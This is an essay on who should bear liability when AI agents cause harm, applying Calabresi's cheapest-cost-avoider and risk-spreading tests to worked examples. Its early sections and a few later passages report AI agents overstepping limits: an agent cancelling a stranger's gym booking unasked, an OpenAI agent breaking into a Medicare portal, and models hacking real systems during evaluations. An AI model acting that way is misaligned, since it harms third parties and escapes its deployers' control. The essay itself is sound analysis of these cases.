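# Who should pay for harm by AI agents: the cheapest cost avoider or the best risk spreader

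## Who could be made to pay when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending payments or changing files, with little human supervision. When an agent's action harms somebody, liability law determines whether the loss falls on the victim, whoever put the agent to work, the firm that trained the model inside it, or an insurer behind one of them. Lawyers and economists have two main tests for who should bear the loss. One assigns it to the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention at the lowest expense. The other assigns it to the best risk spreader, the party that can divide a loss among many people most cheaply, through prices, insurance or shareholders. The same firm often meets both tests. When different parties meet them, the choice of test affects how much anybody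 spends on making agents behave as intended.

Few people were using AI agents in 2025, so the subject was mostly hypothetical, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) relied largely on imagined cases. By the middle of 2026 there were real cases.

### Two incidents in Australia

In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew described using an AI agent to book his gym classes because he was tired of doing it himself. He had set up OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent, and ran it on Anthropic's model Claude. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent was testing what it could do when, without being asked, it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. Andrew told it to reverse the change, but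 it could not, and nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place.

The other case involved the Australian government. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It notified the agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes these dates from emails that a minister tabled in parliament. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The breach also gave the government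 another argument for the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

In July, OpenAI said that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations from a test environment run by another company.

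### What each party controls

In the gym case, Anthropic was the developer, the firm that trains the model on which an agent runs. Andrew was the deployer, the firm or person that puts an agent to work on the deployer's own tasks. He was also the user, the person who gives the agent instructions. In a company, the deployer and the user are usually different, since the company installs the agent and an employee tells it what to do. The customer who lost a place was an outsider, someone harmed by an agent who has no contract with its developer or deployer.

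The developer decides how the model is trained, tests it before release and sets the limits it should respect, and the developer's changes affect every agent built on that model. The deployer chooses which agent to use and for what purpose, which accounts and files it can reach, and whether a human checks its actions before they take effect. The user words the task, and the wording can matter more than one might expect. The journalist Graham Barlow, quoted by The Next Web, now ends every instruction to an agent by telling it to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to do nothing irreversible without asking.

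Outsiders who run computer systems can secure them better, but a person waiting in a queue for a gym class can take no precautions. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and advised operators of online services to scan their software for weaknesses and check who is using it (ASD 2026).

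No party sees the whole risk. Gabison and Xian observe that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect. Even users who can tell may be unable to repair it, and suppliers cannot foresee every way customers will use their agents. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few legal precedents settle who pays when both developer and deployer have shaped what a model did. The Trump administration is nonetheless relying on existing liability law, rather than new rules, to keep AI companies careful.

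Real chains can also be longer. OpenClaw stood between Anthropic's model and Andrew, and a business may run an agent that a second company customised on a model that a third company hosts. The Next Web's account of the gym case cites Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, on who might have to pay: the user, whoever designed the agent software, the developer of the model, and even the operator of the booking system. The agent itself is not on the list because it is not a legal person and cannot owe money. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had both trained the model and set it to work, so there was no second firm to share the cost.

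### Negligence and strict liability

A person who suffers a loss bears it unless a liability rule shifts it to someone else. The two basic liability rules for accidents are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a party pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

If the gym customer sued for negligence, the argument would be about conduct. The security researcher Florian Roth has pointed to Andrew, who asked the agent whether it could move him to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so. But the agent had made the cancellation before Andrew asked. Barlow blamed the booking system for being so easy to break. A court would have to weigh these points, and would also need evidence on whether Anthropic had trained and tested the model carefully enough. If everyone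 in the chain had taken reasonable care, the customer would recover nothing.

Under strict liability, most of this dispute would disappear, though the parties could still disagree about whether the agent caused the loss and how large the loss was. Choosing strict liability over negligence would not settle which firm owes the money, because a legislature could make the developer strictly liable, or the deployer, or both.

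A victim's chances of compensation depend a good deal on the liability rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that, under current law, American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry has few settled norms to measure a firm against. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The same inference seems reasonable when an agent deletes a stranger's booking, though it is less obvious who is at fault.

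American law uses both strict liability and negligence, and software fits awkwardly between them. Gabison and Xian explain that makers of defective products are usually strictly liable. For design defects, though, courts often ask whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker took enough care. Service providers are usually liable only if they were negligent, and Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. A business that delegates work to a person can be liable for negligently choosing or supervising that person. Under vicarious liability, it can also owe damages for an employee's wrongs on the job even if the business itself was not at fault. A broader idea, enterprise liability, would make a business pay for the accidents typical of its activity, whether or not it was at fault.

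### Three costs and two tests

Most of the vocabulary of this debate comes from Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a judge, and his 1970 book. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman (2005) ranks it as the most important book in half a century on the theory of tort, the law of civil wrongs, including accidents. Calabresi wanted accident law to hold down three costs.

The primary cost is the harm itself plus what people spend to prevent it. A precaution that costs more than the harm it would avert is a waste, so some accidents are not worth preventing. The secondary cost is the burden of a loss that is not spread among many people. A bill for $1 million will ruin most households, while a million people who pay a dollar each will hardly notice. This reasoning assumes that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more dollars that person has. *Guido Calabresi and the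 Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (Hackney, 2014) recounts that Calabresi criticised economists for refusing to accept this assumption. The tertiary cost is administration, which covers the courts, lawyers and claims handlers that any system of prevention and spreading needs.

The cheapest-cost-avoider test is meant to reduce the primary cost, and the best-risk-spreader test the secondary cost. In principle they can work in sequence, first preventing the accidents worth preventing and then spreading the cost of the rest. But one liability rule has to do both jobs. If a deployer with three employees bears the loss, it has a strong reason to supervise the agent, but a single accident may bankrupt it. If the loss is spread over all of the developer's customers, nobody goes bankrupt, but that deployer has less reason to supervise its agent.

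Either approach is complicated to administer. To find the cheapest cost avoider among a developer, a maker of agent software, a deployer and a user, a court needs evidence of what each could have done and what it would have cost. If the harm is a lost place in a gym class, that inquiry would cost many times the loss. A cruder rule that always holds the same party liable may work better overall, even if that is sometimes the wrong party.

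Coleman, a former student of Calabresi's, has come to think that this framing did more harm than good. It replaces the question of whether one person should compensate another with the question of what society should do about accidents in general, and it treats cost as what matters about them. Accidents can also involve wrongs and violated rights, and one might think that tort law exists to address those. Calabresi treated justice as a limit on the pursuit of lower costs, but Coleman and Hackney both find that he says little in the book about what justice requires. The objection also applies to AI agents. Many people would feel that Andrew owes the other customer something, even after learning that Anthropic or the gym could have prevented the cancellation at lower cost, and neither test accounts for that feeling.

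### Why outsiders cannot bargain

A well-known argument holds that who pays might not matter, at least for efficiency. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crop a year and three steers destroy 6, at $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he keeps the third steer only if the extra meat is worth more than that $3 plus his other costs of keeping it. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep two steers instead of three. Turning down the offer means giving up $3, so the third steer costs him the same as before and he makes the same decision. With four steers, the damage would reach $10 while a fence costs $9, so the fence is cheaper whoever is liable for the crops.

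The legal rule therefore changes who is richer but not the size of the herd. But this result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If these steps cost more than the parties would gain from a bargain, they won't make one, and the legal rule determines the outcome.

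Developers and deployers are fairly close to Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser, since they already have a contract. If the law places a loss on deployers that the developer could prevent more cheaply, deployers can pay a higher price for a safer model or a promise of reimbursement. Gabison and Xian accordingly suggest letting providers and users divide liability by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable initially. Calabresi was more cautious about relying on such contracts. In 1965 he argued that the initial allocation matters even between parties who already deal with each other, and that it should depend on, among other things, who can better judge the risk, who can better reflect it in prices and who can insure against it more cheaply. The list, reproduced in Medema (2014), *Juris Prudence*, mixes considerations of prevention and risk spreading.

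Outsiders, by contrast, have little chance to bargain before the harm occurs. The gym customer did not know that Andrew's agent existed, and could hardly have paid him to keep it away from the waiting list. Calabresi made the same point about drivers and pedestrians, who have no dealings with one another until they collide. To bargain beforehand, everyone a car might hit would have to meet with everyone who might be driving it. Even if they could, each pedestrian would do best to let the others pay for safer driving, and a few such free riders can prevent an agreement.

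When outsiders bear the loss, the price of the activity that harms them stays too low. Making pedestrians pay for collisions does not raise the price of a car, so it discourages nobody from buying one. Calabresi at first thought a similar problem arose even in Coase's case, where bargaining is costless, because freeing ranchers from liability makes ranching more profitable and so draws more people into it. He withdrew the objection in 1968, reasoning that costless bargains would correct the surplus of ranchers too. Without those bargains, the problem remains. If outsiders absorb the harm that AI agents do, agents look cheaper than they are and firms will deploy too many of them. The legal rule has to settle nearly all of how losses are divided between outsiders and the firms in the chain, but between developer and deployer it matters only to the extent that their contracts fail to correct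 it.

### One developer and 1,000 deployers

An example with invented numbers helps show how the two tests conflict. One developer supplies an agent to 1,000 deployers. Each year, each deployment has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm to an outsider. On average, ten deployments cause harm each year, so the expected harm is $10 million a year.

Two precautions are available. The developer can make an alignment investment, spending money to make its models reliably do what people intend and stay within authorised limits. This would cost it $2 million a year and halve the chance of harm in each of the 1,000 deployments. A deployer can supervise its own agent, for instance by having an employee approve the riskier actions. This would cost the deployer $4,000 a year and halve the chance of harm only in its own deployment. The outsiders can take no precaution themselves and have no contract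 through which they could pay anyone else to take one.

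## Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

The total yearly cost in this example depends on who takes precautions. If both the developer and the deployers do, the harm halves twice, from $10 million to $2.5 million.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Deployers only | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million |
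| Developer only | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Developer and deployers | $6 million | $2.5 million | $8.5 million |

Total cost is lowest when the developer invests and the deployers do not supervise. After the developer's investment, the expected harm from one deployment is $5,000 a year. Supervision would cost a deployer $4,000 and prevent $2,500 of that harm.

Calabresi defined the cheapest cost avoider in his 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*, with a thought experiment. An arbitrarily chosen person must bear all the accident costs but may pay others to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party this person would gain most by paying. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of Calabresi and Hirschoff's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), repeats the thought experiment. In the example, paying the developer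 $2 million averts $5 million of harm, a gain of $3 million, while paying the deployers to supervise gains only $1 million. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though supervision would be worthwhile if the developer did nothing.

### Liability on the deployers or on the developer

Suppose the law makes each deployer strictly liable for the harm its agent does. Each then faces expected damages of $10,000 a year and will spend $4,000 on supervision, because that reduces the damages by $5,000. Each deployer bears $9,000, for a total of $9 million. The deployers could do better by funding the developer's investment at $2,000 each. Their expected damages would fall to $5,000 without any supervision, so each would bear $7,000.

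No deployer will spend $2 million on its own to save a few thousand, so the deployers would have to pay jointly. But the investment improves the model for everyone who uses it, so a deployer that lets the other 999 pay bears only $5,000, while each of the others bears about $7,000. If many deployers reason this way, they won't raise the money, they will go back to supervising, and the total cost will stay at $9 million.

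The developer might get around this by charging more for the safer model. A deployer that believed the new model was half as likely to cause harm would pay up to $4,000 more for it, which is twice the cost of the investment per deployer. But deployers may not know how safe the model is. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) describes diners who know the average risk of food poisoning but cannot tell one restaurant's kitchen from another's. If restaurants are not liable, a cleaner one cannot charge more for its meals, so all of them take too little care. Similarly, if deployers cannot measure how well aligned a model is, a developer that spends $2 million on alignment may be unable to recover the money.

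If the developer is strictly liable, what the deployers know matters much less. The developer faces $10 million in expected damages and can cut that to $5 million by spending $2 million on alignment. It therefore invests, pays for the remaining harm and passes the total cost of $7 million on in its prices. This example treats alignment as an ordinary precaution with a known effect, although much of it is research with uncertain results that competitors can copy.

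### The Hand formula and the best decision maker

The best-known formula for negligence comes from a 1947 case about a sunken barge. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998) recounts the facts. While moving another vessel in New York Harbor, a tug's operators had to adjust the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C*, which had nobody aboard. They did it badly, and the barge broke away, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo that belonged to the US government. The tug's side argued that the barge's owner had been careless too, and Judge Learned Hand agreed. He reasoned that a party should take a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, is less than PL, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Keeping an attendant on the barge that day would have cost the owner less than the expected loss from leaving it unattended.

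In the agent example, the developer's B of $2 million should be compared with the $5 million of harm that the investment would avert, not the whole $10 million. Harvard's *Legal Theory* illustrates this with a roof exposed to sparks. A coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected damage from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the last $10. Together the coats cost less than the $100 they save, but the second is a waste of money, as is adding supervision to alignment in the agent example.

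A court can go wrong by applying the formula to one party at a time. If the developer has done nothing, each deployer's B of $4,000 is also less than the $5,000 of harm that deployer could avert, so everyone in the chain is negligent. If they expect a court to judge each of them as though the others had done nothing, they will all take precautions, at a total cost of $8.5 million.

Calabresi and Hirschoff found a related flaw in the old rule of contributory negligence, under which careless victims recover nothing. Suppose an injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. Because the victim would be careless not to spend the $50, the injurer can leave the precaution to the victim, which costs $45 more than necessary. Feldman and Frost show that a court can correct this by placing the loss on the side with the cheaper precaution when both sides were negligent.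 In their model, where either side can prevent the accident entirely, the corrected rule always produces the lowest total cost. But the court has to know what each side's precautions would have cost.

Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts stop making this calculation and instead decide which party was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of preventing them, and to act on the comparison. That party should bear the loss even if its conduct was reasonable. In *Neologisms Revisited* (2005), Calabresi calls this party the best decision maker and treats the phrase as another name for the cheapest cost avoider. He compares the rule to how markets treat business losses, where people who go into the shoe business and fail lose their money without a trial over whether they could have known it was a bad idea.

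The best decision maker depends on what each side can do with its knowledge. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that causes a user's leg to fall off in 0.0001% of cases. A warning with the exact odds doesn't help users much, because they cannot tell whether they are among those who will be harmed. The manufacturer can look for a safer product, or for a test that identifies the people at risk. Once the product comes with such a test, the best decision maker depends on the user's alternatives. If the product is a cosmetic with many close substitutes, the user is probably the better decision maker. If it is the only drug that will save the user's life, the manufacturer is still the better decision maker, because the user has no real choice.

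A general notice that an AI agent can make mistakes does not help a deployer work out which of its tasks will go wrong. The deployer would be better able to prevent harm if the developer warned that the agent tends to look for ways around access restrictions, and if conventional software could do the same job.

The same reasoning applies inside a firm. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that an employer can be a better decision maker than a careless worker, because it knows workers are sometimes careless and can buy equipment that is harder to misuse (this was less true of coal miners, who worked largely out of their employers' sight). A company that gives its staff an agent likewise knows that some of them will word their instructions badly, and it can choose what the agent can access.

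### How many agents, as well as how carefully

Negligence and strict liability can both lead the developer to invest. Under negligence, it invests to avoid liability, and outsiders bear the remaining $5 million of harm. Under strict liability, it invests to reduce what it will owe, and it pays the $5 million itself. The total is $7 million either way, but only because the example fixes the number of deployments at 1,000.

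Shavell shows that negligence and strict liability have different effects on the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity people do, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Under negligence, a taxi driver who takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians the taxi still hits. Fares therefore don't cover this harm, and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares have to cover it, so passengers take fewer.

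After the developer's investment, the AI agent still causes $5,000 of harm per deployment. Under negligence, a deployer for whom the agent is worth $4,000 a year more than it costs will keep it, although the deployment does $1,000 more harm than good. Strict liability on the developer would add about $5,000 to the price, and the deployer would give the agent up. Strict liability on deployers would also discourage this deployment, so this is a reason for strict liability but not for placing it on one firm rather than the other.

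Shavell assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. In the taxi case he also assumes that the victims' behaviour makes no difference. This last assumption does not hold for outsiders who run online services, since they can secure their systems and decide what to put online. When both sides' behaviour matters, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and how careful each side was can give everybody the right incentives, because injurers will choose the right activity level only if they bear the entire loss, and the same is true of victims.

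### When both firms have to act

Suppose that supervision costs $2,000 per deployment instead of $4,000. Precautions by both the developer and the deployers are then worthwhile. If both act, the precautions cost $4 million and $2.5 million of harm remains, for a total of $6.5 million. If only the developer or only the deployers act, the total is $7 million.

Strict liability on the developer alone is then not enough, because deployers have no reason to pay for supervision when somebody else pays for the harm. The developer could offer a discount of a little over $2,000 for supervised use, since supervision would save it $2,500 in damages. But it would have to check that the supervision was real, and an employee who approves every action without reading it looks the same in the records as one who is paying attention. Liability on the deployers alone is not enough either, because they would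 supervise but have the same trouble as before in buying alignment.

A different problem arises when one party should act and nobody knows which. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, give the example of two bystanders on opposite banks of a river where somebody is drowning. Only one needs to help, ideally the one who can do so more easily. If a court will later hold that person liable, but neither knows how hard a rescue would be for the other, both have a reason to hold back, because the rescuer alone would bear the burden of a rescue that spares them both the risk of liability. They call the result a tragedy of common safety.

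Something similar could happen with AI agents if a model's developer assumes that the agent software will ask for confirmation before deleting anything, while the software's maker assumes that the developer has trained the model to be cautious. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour fines for omitting a required precaution. A fine is due whether or not an accident occurs, so nobody can escape it by relying on someone else's care. They acknowledge that they describe an ideal regulator, and leave out problems such as capture by the firms it regulates.

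### Developers and the people who check their systems

Two groups of economists have modelled the division of liability between an AI developer and a human who can check its system. In *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022), a manufacturer chooses an algorithm's quality and price. A human operator buys its prediction and can then make an effort to judge what is at stake before deciding what to do. For example, a doctor might receive a prediction that a patient has cancer and would still have to work out whether intensive treatment would help that patient.

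Strict liability on operators works well if they know how accurate the algorithm is. They pay more for a better algorithm because it reduces what they expect to owe, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve it. But people often trust automated advice too much. Operators who overestimate the algorithm will pay for accuracy it does not have, and the manufacturer will underinvest. If the manufacturer bears all the liability instead, operators make no effort to judge for themselves. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore recommend sharing the liability, with enough left on operators that they still make that effort. They find that making the manufacturer liable only if the algorithm falls below a required level of quality is better still and generally produces the best possible outcome, but a court has to be able to set that level and measure it.

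De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, focus on the case where the user of an AI system cannot observe how much its developer has spent on reliability. The user is a professional, such as an architect, who can take a safe course or a more profitable one that may harm third parties, and the system advises which to take. Its advice is always correct when the system is reliable and correct half the time when it is not, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time gives correct advice 90% of the time. The professional can pay to check the advice, which exposes some errors but not all.

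If the professional is liable, they do the right amount of checking, but the developer has no reason to spend money that nobody can see. Making the developer liable encourages that spending but discourages checking. It can even reduce the use of AI, because some professionals know that they would not bother to check and that their reputations would still suffer if something went wrong, so they avoid the system.

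De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding professionals liable is worthwhile only when it is needed to get them to do checks that matter. As AI systems improve, checking becomes unnecessary and the best rule shifts towards holding the developer liable. The transition may not be smooth, because in their model better technology can lead professionals to stop checking while it is still worthwhile, and professionals who become better at checking can lead the developer to spend less on accuracy. A compromise is to excuse professionals who checked and hold the developer liable instead. This requires evidence that they checked, but it leaves fewer cases in which it is best to hold professionals liable whether or not they checked.

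In both models, a human makes the final decision, as when an employee approves each of an agent's actions. They fit the gym case less well because the agent cancelled the booking before Andrew knew about it. When the user has no chance to check, one of the main reasons for holding them liable is gone. The user then controls only whether to use an agent for the task and what to give it access to.

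### Misaligned behaviour and misuse

The cheapest cost avoider can change with the kind of accident, even between the same two parties. In the gym case, Anthropic could have prevented the unrequested cancellation by training its model better, which could also have prevented similar behaviour in every other copy. If Andrew had ordered the cancellation, he could have prevented the harm at no cost by not giving the order, while Anthropic would have had to train its model to tell illegitimate cancellations from the many legitimate ones.

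In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) considers the developer generally the cheapest cost avoider for agents, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards. But Herbosch does not think the developer alone should be responsible when a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. Users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice, and developers should have to tell users about the system's limits.

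A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, takes the point about users much further. It opposes a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent it. The commentary argues that brokers and investment advisers, who have compliance teams, are far better placed than a model's developer to avoid violations. It adds that even for a private individual, legal advice about one known activity usually costs less than a developer's programme to guard against every possible violation. It also warns that claimants would pursue the AI company because it has the most money, even when a user was plainly responsible.

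The argument about private individuals rests on the wrong comparison. A provider's programme covers all of its users, so the programme's cost should be compared with the cost of legal advice for all of them. In the agent example, supervision costs $4,000 per deployer, or $4 million for all 1,000 deployers, which is twice the $2 million cost of alignment.

The case against provider liability is stronger when the user does wrong deliberately. A fraudster can refrain from fraud at no cost, while the provider has to defend against someone who will keep rewording a request until a safeguard fails. But liability does little to deter a fraudster who can't be found or has no money, and in those cases the provider may be the cheapest avoider the law can reach. Edelman (2010) makes a similar point about the web in *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse*, where he argues that the operators of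 online systems could prevent or mitigate considerable fraud against users. It seems hard to say in general whether AI providers are the cheapest avoiders of their users' wrongdoing, because a provider can probably block a common and recognisable type of fraud cheaply but is unlikely to be able to judge whether a particular share sale is legal.

### The best algorithmic risk governor

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, wants to replace the test altogether. In the accidents for which Calabresi developed it, the party best placed to prevent the harm was often also best placed to weigh the costs. Segal argues that AI has separated these two abilities. When an AI system contributes to an injury, the physician, driver or loan officer on the spot looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no meaningful control over the system's risks. Segal would instead place liability on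 the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and govern those risks at scale. Signs that a party fits this description include control over the system's training data, architecture and monitoring, and a view of its risks across a whole population.

This is a good criticism of courts that look no further than the last person who could have intervened, but a weaker one of Calabresi. A physician who cannot detect an algorithm's error cannot weigh its costs or do anything about it, so the physician would not be the cheapest cost avoider under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test either. Segal openly builds on their idea of the best decision maker, which Calabresi equates with the cheapest cost avoider. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's example, the manufacturer of the dangerous product is also liable largely because it can study risks across all of its users. Most of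 Segal's proposal therefore looks like their 1972 test with a list of the evidence that matters for AI.

Segal's complaint does reflect a real distinction, however. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa mention earlier work by Gilles that separates the party best suited to analyse costs and benefits from the party best suited to act on the analysis. For example, a developer might see in its data that a diagnostic tool misleads tired doctors, while only the hospital can change their shifts. Calabresi and Hirschoff knew that different parties could be best suited to the two roles, and thought courts would then have to weigh one party's advantage against the other's.

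Segal's list could make that weighing harder, because it mostly covers what developers and other upstream firms know and control. A court that applied it item by item would tend to choose the developer even where a deployer could have prevented the harm at much lower cost, for example by not giving an agent the password to the payroll system. Courts would do better to use the list as evidence of who could decide and act than as a separate test.

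### When courts do not know who is cheapest

Courts may lack the information that any of these tests requires. Herbosch notes that it can be unclear whether an agent did harm because its developer was careless or because even a very good system sometimes fails, and that lawyers and judges without technical expertise will struggle to tell. The problem also arises outside AI. A Cato Institute article on car accidents argues that negligence requires courts and drivers to evaluate trade-offs they are not equipped to judge, and proposes making car manufacturers liable instead. Cato's commentary on AI and securities law takes a quite different approach.

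Calabresi ranks four ways of reducing accident costs by how much the authorities have to know. Prohibiting conduct requires the most knowledge, then judging fault, then identifying the best decision maker. Placing the loss on the "best briber", the party that can best find out who should take precautions and pay them to do it, requires the least. In theory, each of the four can minimize the total cost. Calabresi thinks only evidence can show which works best in a given setting, and admits that he did not look for it in his 1970 book.

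If a court could not tell whether alignment or supervision was cheaper in the example, it would still have a reason to start by placing the loss on the developer, which already does business with all 1,000 deployers. The developer can invest in alignment, charge less for supervised use, or stop supplying customers whose agents keep causing harm. The deployers would have to find one another and reach an agreement before they could pay the developer for anything.

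This reasoning assumes that the developer has contracts with the people who use its model. A developer that lets anyone download the model may not know who runs it and has little opportunity to reward those users for being careful. The better briber may then be the company that turns the model into an agent and sells it to deployers.

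## Placing the loss on whoever profits and can spread it

In the running example, $5 million a year of harm remains after the developer has invested in alignment. Under the cheapest-cost-avoider test, one reason to make the firms bear this loss is that people otherwise use too many agents. But the test doesn't treat compensating the victims as a goal in itself.

Three other arguments support making a business pay, and people often treat them as one. The fairness argument is that whoever profits from an activity should also bear its costs. The deep-pocket argument is that a rich defendant should pay because it can afford to. The spreading argument, which underlies the best-risk-spreader test, is that many small losses hurt less than one large one. These arguments may favour different defendants. A three-person firm that makes money from an agent takes the profit, but it isn't rich and has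 few customers over whom to spread a loss. A millionaire who runs an agent as a hobby can afford to pay, but doesn't profit from the agent and has no customers over whom to spread a loss. An insurer can spread losses from an activity it took no part in.

### An exploding bottle

The classic statement of the spreading argument comes from *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a California Supreme Court case. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded, severing nerves and muscles in her thumb and palm. She could not identify anything the bottler had done wrong, and somebody had thrown away the broken pieces. The court still upheld the jury's verdict for her. The jury could infer negligence from the explosion because the bottler had controlled the gas pressure and the inspection, and sound bottles do not ordinarily explode if people handle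 them carefully.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a different rule. He thought that if juries could infer negligence regardless of the bottler's evidence of care, the law was already close to strict liability and courts should say so openly. He would have made manufacturers liable for injuries from any defect in a product they sold knowing that nobody would inspect it before use. He reasoned that manufacturers, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others. An injury can also overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure the risk and distribute it among the public "as a cost of doing business".

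Traynor also noted that customers could already recover from a shop that sold them a dangerous product, without proving fault, and that the shop could then recover the money from its supplier. He thought a single claim against the manufacturer would be less wasteful. The same argument applies when an outsider sues a deployer, which sues the maker of its agent software, which sues the developer.

Traynor could treat preventing harm and spreading losses as a single policy because the bottler could do both well and the restaurant had done nothing to the bottles. Deployers of AI agents, however, control part of the risk. Traynor's rule also required a defect, which is easier to recognise in a bottle that explodes than in an agent that cancels a booking.

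Calabresi separated the two policies in a 1961 article, *Some Thoughts on Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*. Geistfeld (2014) recounts in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* that leading scholars then saw the choice between individual fault and a wide distribution of losses as tort law's central policy issue. Calabresi replied that "to say 'risk distribution' is really to say very little". The term could mean charging accident costs to the right activities so that prices guide people well, spreading losses across society, or reaching a just distribution of gains and losses.

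Spreading a loss widely can conflict with placing it on whoever profits. A tax-funded scheme would spread the cost of exploding bottles over more people than any bottler could, but the price of cola would no longer include that cost. If spreading were all that mattered, the state might be the best defendant for harm by AI agents.

### Who takes the profit

Geistfeld uses an example to show what we miss by looking only at total cost. A community of 100 people has to choose between two liability rules. The first makes everybody better off by 1 unit of welfare, for a total gain of 100. The second makes 99 people better off by 1.1 units each and one person worse off by 8, for a total gain of 100.9. A planner who considers only the total will choose the second rule, even though it hurts one person.

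The same choice arises when an AI agent saves 99 people some time but causes a stranger a large loss. If each of the 99 gave the stranger about 0.09 units, the stranger would end up with a gain of 1, and each of the 99 would still have slightly more than 1. With this compensation, everybody would be at least as well off as under the other rule.

Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, builds a theory on a similar intuition. Keating starts from an 1897 lecture in which Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked that tort law came from a time of isolated wrongs, while the courts of his day mostly dealt with accidents that well-known businesses routinely caused. A railway or a factory cannot predict whom it will injure next year, but it can estimate how many people and include the cost in its prices. Keating argues that such a business may act reasonably in imposing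 the risk but acts unreasonably if it then refuses to pay for the injuries, because it could divide their cost among everyone who benefits from the activity instead of leaving it on a few victims.

Keating's fairness argument therefore depends on the ability to spread losses. When two individuals have an isolated accident, one of them must bear the entire loss, and Keating accepts that negligence may be the fairer rule. A firm with thousands of agents at work looks like a railway, but Andrew, booking his own gym classes, looks more like one of those individuals.

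The main illustration is a 1968 case, *Bushey v. United States*. One night in March 1963, a drunken sailor named Lane was returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. For no reason that the court could discover, he turned three wheels on the drydock wall that controlled the flooding of the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and both it and the dock partly sank. The dock's owner sued the government as Lane's employer.

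Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable, although he doubted that this would prevent accidents. The dock's owner could have put locks on the valves, as most modern drydocks had. Friendly conceded that liability would spread the loss, but wrote that being "better able to afford damages" did not by itself make a defendant liable. He reasoned instead that a business cannot fairly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities. Damage by crew members crossing the dock, drunk or sober, was such a risk. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would have owed nothing, because its activities there created no risk beyond those of ordinary life.

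The gym's booking system resembles the unlocked valve. Better security might have been the cheapest way to prevent the cancellation, but on Friendly's reasoning that would not excuse a business that sends agents out to use such systems. Agents that look for a way round an obstacle are at least as characteristic of that business as drunken sailors are of running a ship.

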